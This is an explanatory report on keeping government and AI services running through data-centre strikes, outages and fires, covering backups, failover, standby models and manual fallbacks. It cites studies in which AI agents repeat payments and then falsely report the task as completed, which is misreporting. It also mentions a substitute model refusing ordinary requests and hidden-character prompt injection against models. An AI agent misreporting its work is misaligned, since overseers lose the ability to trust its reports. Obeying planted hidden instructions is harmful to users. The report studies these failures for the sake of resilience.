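Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank restored its mobile banking on Wednesday, March 4, after a 48-hour outage. The outage also disrupted its online banking and customer contact center, so customers who could not use the app could not easily phone the bank either. Customers of First Abu Dhabi Bank, Emirates NBD and Emirates Islamic also had trouble with digital services, according to Nagraj (2026), in *UAE banks and financial companies 'operating normally', Central Bank says*.

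Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank did not give a cause, and Nagraj found the link to AWS unclear. Christian lists the bank among those affected by the damage to AWS. The timing fits, because 48 hours before Wednesday is Monday, when the second zone failed. A bank that had spread its systems over several zones would probably have kept running on Sunday and failed on Monday. On Thursday, the central bank's governor, Khaled Balama, said that banks were operating "without disruption nationwide". This may have been true that morning, but it understated the disruption that week.

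The taxi and food delivery company Careem, the delivery company Talabat and the payment firms Alaan and Hubpay also had outages. They were working again within days, while the bank's app was still down. EnterpriseAM's *AWS signals its Mideast services aren't coming back online soon* reports that services were returning as they moved to AWS regions in Europe, the US and Asia. EnterpriseAM had moved its own website and filled in the missing data by hand from local copies. A news site can do this in a day or two because it has little confidential data and needs nobody's permission.

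The effect on government services is harder to establish. AWS confirmed that the damage had impaired services used by government entities, according to The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026), but its status posts did not name any. Government agencies in Bahrain were at risk because they had to choose cloud services over their own servers. Bahrain introduced this requirement in 2017, the first country in the Middle East and Africa to do so, according to AWS's *Bahrain's cloud-first success story*, which is marketing but should be reliable on this point. What the agencies lost when AWS's Bahrain region went offline in April would have depended on whether they kept copies outside the country.

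### Did the law keep copies at home?

UAE law made it difficult, but not illegal, for banks to keep copies of customer data abroad. Chambers' *Customer data protection in the UAE banking sector* explains that a bank may share confidential customer data outside the country only with the central bank's approval and the customer's prior written consent. A bank with a million customers therefore needs written consent from all of them, or a way to exclude those who don't give it. A partial copy is of limited use for restoring a bank, because the customers it includes also exchange payments with those it leaves out.

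Some banks had previously asked to use disaster recovery sites abroad as a precaution, executives at two of them told Unlock Blockchain. After the strikes, the UAE's central bank began to consider such requests case by case, without permanently changing its policy. On March 10, Semafor's *UAE banks move data abroad following Iran strikes* (2026) reported that the central bank had issued short-term certificates allowing banks to move some data abroad. No other Gulf country had made a similar change by then.

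Christian writes that customers under such rules "couldn't legally move their data" and had to wait for the local data centers to recover. Certificates later eased this restriction for banks, but they arrived only after the damage and were of little use for copying any files that S3 could no longer read.

None of this proves that the law caused anyone to lose data. The documented harm to banks is mostly days without an app, and Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank said the disruption had not compromised customer data. The law also did not require banks to keep everything with AWS, since Microsoft and Oracle have cloud regions in the UAE too. A bank that kept both copies in a single AWS region complied with the law, but did so by choice. However, the law did rule out the most obvious remedy, a copy outside the range of the attack, until after the attack.

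### Distance against control

Governments still have reasons to keep data at home after the strikes. A copy in Frankfurt falls under German law, and if an American company runs the servers, American courts may also be able to demand it. Under the UAE's rules, the customer's written consent has to mention that the data may be accessed in foreign legal proceedings. Regulators also want to be able to inspect the systems they supervise. The UAE central bank has launched a "sovereign financial cloud" with the cloud company Core42 for the institutions it licenses. Experts at the law firm Pinsent Masons link the project to regulators' wish for closer access.

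A service that runs entirely inside a country can also continue if somebody cuts the submarine cables. A war that threatens data centers may threaten cables too, and a Gulf ministry whose only working copy is in Frankfurt could then lose access to it even if the servers are undamaged.

International banks complain that they have to duplicate their data storage in each Gulf country, and AWS urged its customers to leave the region. Both have commercial reasons for wanting looser data storage rules, since the banks would save money and AWS rents out capacity in the other regions it recommended. Christian, of the research firm TeleGeography, expects that governments may eventually have to amend their laws to allow foreign backups. Until they do, a customer that backs up its data abroad to protect it from missile strikes risks a fine.

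Encryption removes part of the conflict. If an agency encrypts its backup before sending it abroad and keeps the key, a foreign court can seize the disks but can't read them. The agency also needs a copy of the key somewhere safe outside the building, perhaps in an embassy, or the backup will be useless after a disaster destroys the building. But encryption protects only a stored copy. To run the service abroad, the agency has to decrypt the claims on foreign servers, and the legal risk returns. A government could therefore allow encrypted backups abroad for nearly everything and decide in advance which services may run there in an emergency. Most tenants with housing claims would probably accept some foreign legal exposure to get their money, but the government may prefer to lose a service that holds the names of informants than to run it abroad.

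### Four ways out, tested on the Gulf

The simplest compromise is a second site in the same country but far from the first. It satisfies the rules on data location and protects against fires, floods and most grid failures. Korea's backup site in Gongju, 50 kilometers from Daejeon, would be far enough away to escape a repeat of the battery fire. A second site offers much less protection against an attacker who can hit targets 400 kilometers apart within a day. Small countries also don't have room to put sites far apart, and Bahrain's main island, for example, is about 50 kilometers long.

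Under an agreement signed in 2017, Estonia keeps copies of important government registers in a "data embassy", a data center in Luxembourg about 1,600 kilometers from Tallinn. The premises have protections similar to those of an embassy, so Luxembourg's authorities can't enter without Estonia's permission. This arrangement comes closest to combining distance with control, but it still depends on cables, on the host's goodwill and on choosing a host that the same enemy is unlikely to attack. In 2018, Bahrain passed a law that lets foreign customers keep data there under their own countries' law, but that legal protection wouldn't have kept the data accessible when the cloud region there went completely offline in April 2026.

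Ukraine moved its data only when war was close. About a week before the Russian invasion in February 2022, parliament changed the rules that had kept government data off foreign clouds, and agencies copied large amounts of it abroad over the following months. PrivatBank, the country's largest bank, moved to Amazon's cloud in under 45 days. The transfer worked, but Ukraine had months of warnings, and most of its data centers survived the first weeks of the war. The UAE had about 17 hours between the first zone's failure and the second's. Copying four petabytes, roughly what PrivatBank moved, would take 37 days over a line of 10 gigabits per second. A government that plans to copy its data when war looks likely is assuming that the war will start slowly enough for it to finish.

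Tom's Hardware reported that the UAE is also considering underground data centers. Rock and concrete would stop a drone like those of March 2026 from reaching the servers. But AWS attributed the outages to interrupted power and to water from firefighting, as well as to structural damage. An underground center would still need power lines, air for its generators and surface equipment to remove heat. Accelerators add to the problem because they need so much cooling. A buried data center would be more likely to keep its data than one in a warehouse, but an attacker could still stop its service by destroying the cooling equipment.

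An encrypted copy stored abroad in peacetime is the best value of these protections against war. It is much cheaper than a bunker and does not require predicting a war. It will not keep the service running during the first day, so an agency that can't tolerate an interruption also needs a second live site, either at home or abroad under an agreement like Estonia's.

### Korea's dispute over control planes abroad

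The debate in Korea is about a different part of the system. The country's National Intelligence Service is revising the security guidelines for government clouds. Under the draft's main proposal, as 한 (2026) described it on September 7 in *공공 클라우드 외산 문턱 낮아지나*, the data plane (the equipment that stores and processes public bodies' data) would stay in Korea, physically separate from other customers' equipment. The control plane could run overseas if software kept it separate from other customers' control systems. The new rules are due to take effect in the second half of 2027, after a grace period of about a year.

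Korean cloud companies first object that the change is unfair. They built separate infrastructure and management systems for the government because the old rules required it, but foreign competitors could now use the large control planes they already run abroad. One company official argued that foreign firms should adapt to the standard instead of the government changing it for them. The companies say they are not trying to keep foreign firms out, though they would benefit from rules that force rivals to build a second control plane in Korea.

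Their second objection is that if a fault in an overseas control plane causes an outage, Korean investigators may be unable to reach the system or question the people who run it. After the Pangyo fire, the science ministry was able to establish that Kakao's activation tool had no second copy. Finding the same fault in Virginia or Dublin might have taken much longer. The companies also want the government to say how much information about agencies' accounts and networks would leave the country. They accept that software separation can be secure but doubt that the government would have enough control over a system abroad.

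A domestic control plane can fail along with the servers it manages. AWS's console failed in the UAE partly because it depended on infrastructure in the damaged zones. AWS got the console working again within about a day by routing traffic away from the damage, although some pages still returned errors. But if a control plane exists only abroad, Korean agencies need the foreign site and the cables to it whenever they want to start a server or switch to a standby. If they lose either, their running servers may carry on for a while, as those in the third UAE zone did, but nobody can move them.

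The guideline should therefore settle how many control planes there should be before settling where the first one goes. With one in Korea and one abroad, each able to do the job alone, either a fire in Daegu or a cut cable would still leave one working. The same applies to the AI platform. The draft may class the platform's GPU servers as part of the data plane, which would keep them in Korea, but the cloud companies say the draft still needs detailed rules on how far to separate public GPUs from private ones.

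### The same bug at every site

Physical separation does not protect against a fault that is already present at every site. On November 12, 2026, Microsoft 365 failed for nearly 24 hours in 74 countries and territories. Users lost email, Teams meetings, the AI assistant Copilot, and the software that manages and protects their devices. Kerravala (2026) reports in *Six days, six outages* that Microsoft traced the outage to a bug it had introduced in July on its network gateway servers. Safeguards meant to contain problems within a region failed, and the fault spread worldwide.

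For this kind of fault, the 5% in the earlier arithmetic rises to nearly 100%. A customer's copies in Europe, Asia and America all sat behind the same gateway software. The boundary between regions was also partly software, and it failed on the same day. Email was down as well, so an office that had planned to email a colleague when Copilot was unavailable could not do so.

Cloud companies usually install a new version in a few places first, so that they can catch bugs before everyone gets it. This works for bugs that cause trouble immediately. Microsoft's bug had been in place for at least 104 days, counting from the end of July. If an agency had kept its standby a month behind on updates, it would still have had the bug. The standby would have had to stay more than three months behind, without any of the security fixes from that period, which is a bad tradeoff for a service exposed to the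 internet.

A standby site can also cause an outage. On November 13, an unintended connection between the disaster recovery environment and the production databases at Workday, which sells payroll and personnel software, caused an outage at more than 10,000 companies. Every standby needs some connection to the original to receive its data, and faults can spread through that connection. The risk grows with how much the connection allows, so a standby that only receives copies is safer than one that can also write to the main database. Separate administrator accounts and a switch that can quickly cut the connection also reduce the risk.

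On the same day, the US Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights nationwide after routers became overloaded with data, and operators canceled 12,462 flights. Kerravala counted six such outages in six days and found no cyberattack behind any of them and no sign that they were connected. Kerravala recommends planning for the failure of an entire service as well as the loss of a data center. Earlier, in October 2025, a global cloud disruption caused faults in a few of the Bahraini government's systems, according to iGA (2025), the authority that runs them, although nobody had attacked the country's data centers.

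These outages weaken the case for separate buildings less than they seem to. Microsoft's lasted less than a day, and a software fault generally ends when engineers find and undo the bad change, unless it has damaged the data. Some customers in the Gulf will never get their data back. If an agency can afford only one protection, it should keep a copy where a physical disaster can't reach it, because that prevents the longer and less reversible loss.

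Protecting against the shorter outages requires a backup that runs different software. The housing agency's backup could be a plain web form, hosted by another company and using another identity service, that collects a tenant's name, telephone number and the date the rent is due. The form would have no AI and no access to the claims database, so it would share few faults with the main service. The agency should also use a separate address system for the form, because tenants couldn't reach either service if a shared one failed.

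## Moving an AI service to another site

The plain web form can record a tenant's name and the date her rent is due, but it can't read her payslips. To restore the AI before the first data center reopens, the agency has to run a model at another site. Copying the model there is easy, but it is harder to find available accelerators and to work out what the AI had already done when the power went off.

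### A terabyte in 13 minutes

Answering questions doesn't change a model's weights, so last month's copy is as good as this morning's. The files are also fairly small. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), stored at one byte each, takes up about one terabyte. Over a line of 10 gigabits per second, copying it takes:

1,000,000,000,000 bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10,000,000,000 bits per second = 800 seconds

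That is about 13 minutes. It is simpler still to keep a copy at every site in advance.

Inference also leaves few records behind. While the model works on a claim, the accelerators hold temporary data computed from the text so far. If that data is lost, the standby can recalculate it from the text, and the tenant waits a little longer or sends her documents again. In this respect, an AI model is easier to restore than the claims database it works with.

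The standby site has to load the model's weights from disk into the memory of its accelerators before it can run the model. With 192 gigabytes of memory on each chip, a one-terabyte model needs at least six chips, and a busy service needs many such groups.

### How much capacity has to stay free

Suppose a service runs at k equal sites, each using a share u of its capacity. If one site burns down, the other k − 1 can take over all the work only if:

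k × u ≤ k − 1, so u ≤ (k − 1) ÷ k

Two sites can each run at no more than half their capacity. With more sites, less of the hardware has to stand idle:

| Equal sites | Highest safe use | Hardware to buy, per unit of work | Work turned away if a site fails at 70% use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 2.0 units | 29% |
| 3 | 67% | 1.5 units | 5% |
| 4 | 75% | 1.33 units | None |

The limit applies to the busiest hour. An agency that averages 50% over the month may well reach 80% on the first Monday, when rent is due.

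If one of two sites fails while both are at 70% use, who loses service depends on a rule that somebody has to write beforehand. Say that each site can handle 1,000 requests a minute, and that at the busiest hour they receive 1,400 between them: 200 from an emergency line, 500 from housing claims and 700 from officials who want their meetings summarized. After one site fails, the other has to drop 400 requests a minute. If the platform treats all requests alike, 57 of the emergency line's 200 fail every minute. If it follows the inherited recovery grades, which put the emergency line and the claims first, only meeting summaries fail, and 300 of those still get through.

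Without such a rule, the result is probably worse than 29%, because surplus requests to an overloaded service wait until they time out instead of being rejected immediately, and people send them again. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025) studied 156 serious incidents between April and June 2025 on Microsoft's platform for running AI models. About 60% started in the software that runs the models, and more than two thirds of those involved timeouts or exhausted resources.

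Finance ministries understandably dislike leaving spare accelerators idle. A compromise is to give them work that can stop at short notice, such as research jobs that save their progress every few minutes. Korea's government, for example, could reserve the right to take over some of its research GPUs within an hour of a disaster. These GPUs would need to be in a different building from the service, connected to the government's network and cleared for citizens' data. Research clusters often meet none of these conditions, so the government would have to make sure they are met in advance.

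### What a reservation guarantees

An agency without its own spare accelerators has to rent some. Microsoft's engineers have moved work away from failed machines, but spare GPU capacity "remains the limiting factor", according to Ranganathan and colleagues, even though Microsoft is one of the world's largest GPU buyers. In June 2026, eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* reported that shortages in memory and chip packaging were affecting cloud prices and companies' access to GPUs.

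By the end of 2026 there were signs of a glut. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply, and The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* cites brokers who think some startups had committed to more servers than they could use. An agency looking for accelerators that December would probably have found them.

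The glut is weak protection against a disaster, though. After the first strike in the UAE, AWS customers waited longer for new servers because so many of them were moving at once. A public agency also can't rent from every provider, since it may need a cleared building inside the country. The glut is more useful as a chance to sign a long contract at a low price.

The contract has to cover moves that can't be scheduled. AWS sells a reservation called Capacity Blocks, which it extended to its two US government regions in June (AWS, 2026). A customer can book one to 64 GPU servers for up to six months, up to eight weeks ahead. AWS recommends this to customers who don't want to pay for reserved servers while they aren't using them. It suits a training run with a planned start, but an agency doesn't know in advance when a fire will force it to move a service, so it can't book the dates.

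Having a block already running doesn't solve the problem either. AWS keeps some spare machines in each block to replace faulty hardware, but customers can't move or split a block, according to traeai's *使用 EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML 和 SageMaker Training Plans*, a repost of AWS guidance. A fire that destroys the building housing the block would probably destroy the spare machines too.

The other product comes closer to what the agency needs. According to AWS's *On-Demand Capacity Reservations and Capacity Blocks for ML*, an On-Demand Capacity Reservation ensures that customers always have access to their reserved capacity for as long as they need it. But each reservation covers only one availability zone. To guard against losing that zone, the agency has to reserve a second set of accelerators elsewhere and pay for them every month, whether it uses them or not. The agency doesn't have to build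 its own standby, but the arithmetic in the table still applies.

### Another model as the standby

If the agency can't run its usual model at the second site, it can run a different one there. Its options depend on who holds the weights.

The vendor of a closed model keeps the weights and decides where the model runs, so Britain can't copy Claude onto a ministry's own servers as a standby for GOV.UK Chat. It can use another region where the vendor offers the model, or another cloud company that sells it. The prompts would stay largely the same in either case, but the service would still depend on the vendor.

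Anyone may download an open-weight model, so a government can store one and run it on its own hardware, even if the vendor is offline or submarine cables are cut. Some of these models are small. Meta's Muse Glimmer, for example, needs only 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, according to Notebookcheck (2026). Notebookcheck recommends a local model as a more dependable fallback than a second subscription, but adds that local models don't match the quality of the large cloud models.

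For reading documents, a weaker model may be good enough. Suppose the usual model misreads 2 payslips in 100 and the standby misreads 6. At ten thousand claims a day:

10,000 × (0.06 − 0.02) = 400 more misread payslips a day

The standby model's errors would leave many tenants with the wrong income on file, but without any model, staff would have to read all ten thousand payslips. The agency could accept these errors for a week if it used the model only to sort claims and had a caseworker check the income before refusing anyone.

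The gap matters more when the AI acts by itself. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested what nine recent models do when they have made a payment or taken some other action but never receive confirmation. When told to do everything exactly once, the strongest models almost always checked whether the action had gone through before trying again, and repeated it in 0.5% of cases. Weaker models repeated it in 18%. A standby model that can sort claims well may therefore be a poor choice for paying them, and the agency should switch off the standby model's ability to pay until the main model returns.

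### Testing the substitute beforehand

A prompt is a set of written instructions, and engineers adjust its wording until a particular model does what they want. Another model may respond differently to the same wording. For example, when given a prompt for "monthly income", the usual model gives the net figure on the payslip, while the substitute gives the gross one. Both are numbers in the right format, so the program accepts them, and the agency starts turning away tenants who qualify.

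An ordinary health check would miss this, because it tests only whether the model answered. In *FailureAtlas*, Pandey and Singh (2026) examined failures in the gateways that distribute requests among several vendors' models. They concluded that the most severe failures are silent, meaning that the gateway reports success while the data are already wrong. In one case, the gateway mixed up parts of the instructions a model was sending to other programs. Their catalog has only five entries, so it shows that such faults exist but not how common they are.

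The safety checks around the model have to work at the second site as well. Some characters are invisible on a screen but readable to a language model, so an attacker can hide instructions in a harmless-looking document. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's engineers added code that strips these characters from users' requests. This protection is in the program rather than the model, so a standby site running an older version of the program wouldn't have it. A substitute model may also refuse requests that the usual model accepts, such as reading an identity document.

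Downloading and storing an open-weight model is therefore not enough to provide a working standby. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) analyzes 705 failures that users of such models reported, and attributes them mainly to the complexity of the software environment, settings and deployment, not to flaws in the models. These are the parts of a system that change while a standby sits unused.

An agency can test a substitute on a few thousand old claims that caseworkers have already decided correctly. It should repeat the test whenever it changes the prompt, the model or the connected programs. It can also send one claim in a hundred through the standby every day and compare the results, which would reveal a problem such as an expired password well before a fire forces the agency to rely on the standby.

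### What has to move with the model

GOV.UK Chat searches official pages before its model writes an answer, and many government assistants work this way. The search index usually stores each passage as a list of numbers calculated by a separate, smaller model. Lists from two different models aren't comparable, so the standby site needs the same small model or a newly built index. The lists for a million passages, at 1,000 four-byte numbers each, take up about 4 gigabytes. Copying them every night is much easier than rebuilding them during an emergency.

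Fine-tuned weights, which come from extra training on an organization's own examples, such as old housing claims, need more care. If the agency loses a public open-weight model, it can download it again, but nobody else has its fine-tuned version. The fine-tuned files also work only with the model they were trained for, so the agency should keep the training examples too, which it can use to adapt another model.

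Tenants may need the logs, even though logs don't help to restart the service. If the AI marked a claim incomplete on the morning of the fire and the tenant appeals, the agency has to show which documents, prompt and model version led to that result. A standby that starts with empty logs can process new claims but still leave the agency unable to defend its earlier decisions.

The standby also needs its own access rights to the claims database, the index and the payment system. These credentials expire, and nobody notices while the standby is unused. Chen and colleagues list expired credentials among the operating errors behind serious incidents at Microsoft. Copying every permission to the standby is unsafe, because agents at the two sites could then both pay the same tenant.

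### A payment made twice

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by operating other programs. Suppose the housing agency's agent orders a payment of 900 euros for a tenant's deposit. The bank makes the payment, but the data center loses power before the agent can record it. The standby agent starts from the last saved state, finds the deposit still marked as unpaid and orders the payment again.

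Restoring an agent from a saved state returns it to an earlier point but doesn't reverse the payments it has made since. *Agent libOS* (2026), which describes a system for running agents, makes the same point about that system's saved states and warns that a missing reply is never evidence that nothing happened.

The standby can check with the bank before paying, but this prevents a double payment only if the bank has finished processing the original order. If that order is still waiting in a queue, the bank's list doesn't include it, so the agent pays again, and the first order may go through ten minutes later. The agent cannot tell a delayed order from one that never arrived. Li proves that no amount of checking can solve this unless the bank guarantees a maximum delay, because an agent that eventually pays again when an order is lost will also do so when an order is delayed long enough.

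The experiment supports this. Li built a simulated office with billing, mail and other services, injected twelve kinds of fault and ran 25,930 trials. When the original request was still on its way, even the strongest models duplicated the action in 56% of cases. When the network delivered one request twice, 74% of cases ended in a duplicate. Agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the trials in which they had duplicated something, so the agency couldn't rely on them to report duplicates. Because Li introduced the faults deliberately, the percentages don't measure how often such faults occur in practice.

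The agent can prevent duplicate payments by attaching a unique label, called an idempotency key, to the order. If the bank receives the same key again, it returns the first result instead of paying again. When every service in Li's simulation accepted these keys, duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. In all the remaining cases, the agent had left the key off the first attempt or changed it on the second.

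So the agent shouldn't choose the key. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, observed the same problem in a small pilot, where a model kept inventing new labels for the same operation. They also examined recorded runs in which an agent's code failed after some of its actions had taken effect. In 30 of 143 cases with a clear outcome, the agent did harm while recovering. In 20 of those 30, it duplicated an action. In the other ten, it deleted something or did something wrong for the first time, such as ordering the wrong product, which no key can prevent. Nearly all the cases came from a simulated shopping app, and many from older models, so the rate for a current agent in a government office could be quite different.

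Losing a site may also destroy the record of what the agent did, a difficulty that most of these experiments leave out. *Nexus* (2026) reports a test in which researchers killed an agent just after an outside service had completed the third of six steps. Across 24 runs with four recovery methods, all the agents finished with the right result, but the outside service recorded 174 actions when only 144 were needed. Without a record of completed steps, the agent repeated the earlier steps as well as the third. The database survived in this test, but it would not survive a fire.

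*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) recommends recording each intended action before sending it and, after a failure, asking the other system what happened. When a public agency makes a housing payment, that record has to reach the second site before the order goes to the bank. This delays the payment by milliseconds, which nobody will notice.

The agency can also build the key from facts it will still have after a fire, such as "claim 48213, deposit, payment 1", so that the standby can work out the same key even if the last few seconds of records are gone. The payment number matters because a key based only on the tenant and the amount would also block next month's rent. Trofimov and Novikov found this problem when they tried to identify actions by content alone, which would have matched legitimate repeats in 30 of their episodes.

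If the bank doesn't accept keys, the standby should stop at every payment whose outcome is unclear and leave it to a person with access to the bank's records. This delay means some tenants will get their deposit a day late.

### How public AI services have failed

Most outages at AI services so far have been short and were not caused by fires. *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) covers the outage reports of eight services from OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI up to August 2024. The table lists the four that had outages for the largest share of the time. The last column gives this share, which is the outage minutes divided by the length of the period. The other four had outages for between 0.1% and 0.3% of the time.

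| Service | Months of data | Outages | Minutes of outage | Share of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's interface for developers | 43 | 104 | 7,891 | 0.4% |
| ChatGPT | 19 | 70 | 5,185 | 0.6% |
| Claude | 14 | 30 | 3,017 | 0.5% |
| Character.AI | 11 | 32 | 3,351 | 0.7% |

The minutes include partial outages, which most users may not have noticed. OpenAI counts a minute of partial outage as 0.3 of a full one, which would roughly halve ChatGPT's total. However, the companies report their own outages, so the totals may be too low. If partial outages are counted in full, none of these four services would have met an agency's requirement for 99.9% availability.

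Finding a fault can take much longer than fixing it. During a ChatGPT outage on April 10, 2024, OpenAI's staff needed two hours and 43 minutes to find the cause, ten minutes to fix it and seven to check the fix. A standby helps in such a case only if someone is allowed to switch to it before the cause is known.

The two Microsoft studies examine incidents inside a provider. Chen and colleagues covered June 2020 to February 2024. Infrastructure caused 27.2% of the serious incidents, configuration 24.5% and bugs in code 21.5%. Customers' mistakes and operating errors caused the rest. AI incidents took about 70% longer to resolve than those in other cloud services, and people rather than automatic monitors detected 38.3% of them, compared with 13.7% in the other services. Many of the AI services were still new, which may explain part of the difference. But repairs were still slow a year later,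 in the period that Ranganathan and colleagues studied. A quarter of the serious incidents lasted more than about 32 hours in April 2025 and 49 hours in May.

Engineers seldom solved these problems by moving the work elsewhere. Failover was the remedy in 2.7% of the serious incidents in the earlier study, and rerouting traffic in 4.5% of those in the later one. These figures are probably low because most incidents were minor, not because failover is of little use for AI services. About 96% of the incidents in the later study affected only one endpoint (an address through which customers reach a model), and nearly half ended without any action. Both studies cover ordinary operation, so an agency can't use them to predict what would happen if it lost a whole building.

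An agency might hope to cover itself by subscribing to several vendors. If three services are each down 0.5% of the time and fail independently, all three are down together for:

0.005 × 0.005 × 0.005 = 0.000000125, or about 4 seconds a year

On the morning of September 3, 2026, outages at ChatGPT, Claude and Grok overlapped for more than an hour, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*. If the services failed independently, that much overlap would be expected to accumulate over about 900 years. The comparison overstates the difference because not every user lost access, but it is hard to attribute the whole difference to chance.

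Two AI services may depend on the same building. Bell (2026), in *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'*, reported that SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, confirmed an outage at its Memphis computing center and apologized to its "compute partners". One partner was Anthropic, a direct competitor, to which SpaceX had rented its Colossus 1 data center for $1.25 billion a month, according to Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*. A customer who paid for Claude and kept Grok as a backup could therefore have relied on the same operator's buildings for both.

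This doesn't explain ChatGPT's outage, which OpenAI attributed to a routing error. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) found no public confirmation of a common cause. CircleID added that Microsoft, Amazon and Cloudflare had reported no major network trouble at the time. Shared busy periods may also explain the link. Chu and colleagues found that failures at OpenAI and Anthropic follow a strong weekly rhythm, presumably because usage and software changes both peak on working days. Services with the same busy hours will fail together more often than the multiplication predicts, even if they share no equipment.

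A second vendor is still worth having, because most outages affect only one vendor. The agency should ask both vendors which data centers serve it and who operates them. For a service that can't stop, an open-weight model on the government's own hardware is a better backup than a subscription to a third vendor.

### Heat, coolant and batteries in AI halls

A government may have plenty of floor space at its backup site and still be unable to power or cool the servers an AI model needs. An ordinary rack of servers draws perhaps 5 to 10 kilowatts, while Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack with 72 accelerators, draws about 120 kilowatts. The data center that burned in Delhi had 1.1 megawatts of power, enough for nine such racks if everything else in the building were switched off.

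So much heat in one rack also leaves less time when cooling fails. Air can't carry it away fast enough, so operators pump liquid through metal plates on the chips. Suppose the pumps stop and the rack contains 50 kilograms of water, which takes 4.2 kilojoules per kilogram to warm by one degree:

120 kilowatts ÷ (50 × 4.2) ≈ 0.6°C per second

The water would warm by 20°C in about 35 seconds. With a 10-kilowatt rack, the same water would take seven minutes. Real systems hold different amounts of liquid. The chips slow down or switch off before they are damaged, so the likely result is a sudden outage rather than a fire. But a UPS that powers the accelerators and not the pumps is nearly useless.

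Liquid cooling systems can leak next to live equipment, and a fault in a shared pipe can stop a whole row of racks. But a liquid-cooled hall needs less outside air, so it avoids a hazard seen at OVHcloud's building in Strasbourg, where the openings that cooled it let smoke through every floor.

Some newer designs put lithium batteries in or beside each rack instead of in a separate UPS room, whereas Korea has been moving lithium batteries away from servers since the Daejeon fire. The rack batteries are much smaller, since a 120-kilowatt rack needs only about 8 kilowatt-hours to run for four minutes, and a small fire may be easier to contain. However, the fire would start next to the most expensive machines in the building, and firefighters might still have to cut the power to all of them.

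The evidence on these hazards is thin. The physics of heat is well understood, and fires in Pangyo and Daejeon showed the damage lithium batteries can do in a data center. But neither those fires nor the ones in Strasbourg and Delhi are known to have started in a hall built for AI. The breakdown of infrastructure failures by Ranganathan and colleagues lists faulty machines and bad settings, with no separate entry for cooling, leaks or fire. Such events may be rare, or operators may record them elsewhere. Nobody has published figures that would let an agency compare the fire risk of an AI hall with that of an ordinary one. For now, the agency has to ask the operator where the batteries are and how long the racks can run after the pumps stop.

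## Doing the work without the AI

If the agency can't run any model, its caseworkers have to read the payslips themselves. A manual fallback is a way for staff to deliver the service without the AI. It requires enough people who still know how to judge a claim, and records they can reach. Staff also need legal authority to decide without the checks that the software normally makes, and practice before an outage so that they already know where to find the forms.

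How well staff can work without the AI depends on what has failed. If only the accelerators are down, caseworkers can still open the claims database, and the work is slow but familiar. If the building that houses the accelerators has burned, caseworkers may also have lost the database, the scanned documents and their email. An agency that has rehearsed only for an accelerator failure doesn't know whether it could handle the loss of the building.

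### How long the queue lasts

Suppose an office receives 10,000 cases a day. It can clear all of them with the AI but only 2,500 without it. After an outage of five working days, the backlog is:

5 × (10,000 − 2,500) = 37,500 cases

New cases keep arriving when the AI returns, so the office can reduce the backlog only with its spare capacity. If it can clear 11,000 cases a day, it has 1,000 to spare:

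37,500 ÷ 1,000 = 37.5 working days

The backlog from a one-week outage takes seven and a half weeks to clear. An outage as long as Daejeon's, which lasted 95 days (about 68 working days), would leave a backlog of 510,000 cases that would take roughly two years to clear.

Suppose the office has cut half its caseworkers because the AI does most of the reading. The remaining staff can clear 1,250 cases a day by hand. The cut may also halve the spare capacity, since a caseworker still has to approve each case when the AI is running.

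| Staffing | Cleared by hand per day | Backlog after five days | Spare capacity per day | Working days to clear it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cuts | 2,500 | 37,500 | 1,000 | 37.5 |
| Half the staff, same spare capacity | 1,250 | 43,750 | 1,000 | 44 |
| Half the staff, half the spare capacity | 1,250 | 43,750 | 500 | 87.5 |
| Nobody left who can do it by hand | 0 | 50,000 | 500 | 100 |

Halving the staff adds only 17% to the backlog, but it more than doubles the recovery time if the spare capacity shrinks too. An office with no spare capacity would look efficient before an outage but would never clear the backlog afterwards.

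How long each tenant waits depends on the order in which staff take cases. If the original office takes them in order of arrival, nobody waits more than about four working days, even though the backlog lasts for 37.5 working days. If it takes each day's new cases first and then the old ones, some tenants wait more than seven weeks. Urgent cases need their own rule. If one claim in ten is urgent, staff could decide all 1,000 urgent claims by hand each day, but they would have to identify them without the AI. The application form should therefore have a box for tenants who face eviction.

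Real backlogs are less even. In June 2024 a ransomware attack hit Synnovis, which runs laboratory tests for hospitals in south east London. In such an attack, criminals lock an organization's data and demand money. The two most affected hospital trusts postponed 1,608 planned procedures and 8,349 outpatient appointments in seven weeks, according to NHS England's *Update on cyber incident* (2024). In the seventh week they postponed 46 procedures, far below the weekly average of 230, but 1,122 appointments, close to the average of 1,193. Presumably the hospitals prioritized operations over outpatient clinics.

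### Paper at two London hospitals

Guy's and St Thomas' is a public health service trust that runs several London hospitals. It had two data centers, one at each of the hospitals it is named after, and had designed each to back up the other. On July 19, 2022, London reached 40°C and both failed on the same afternoon, which disabled most of the 371 systems that doctors, nurses and office staff used. Guy's and St Thomas' (2023) described what happened in its *Review of the Guy's and St Thomas' IT Critical Incident*.

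Forecasters had issued a red warning for heat four days earlier. Staff had planned to cool the equipment outside the St Thomas' data center with a hose, but a broken connector delayed them. They had no such plan at Guy's and struggled to find a water supply there. The cooling units at Guy's were close to the end of their working life, and that data center reached 50.3°C, about 30 degrees above normal. At St Thomas', disks failed even though the trust found that the center had stayed within the manufacturer's temperature limit. Old equipment, dry air and heat probably all contributed. A 2018 report had recommended moving the St Thomas' cooling equipment to a spot with better airflow, but the trust had not moved it.

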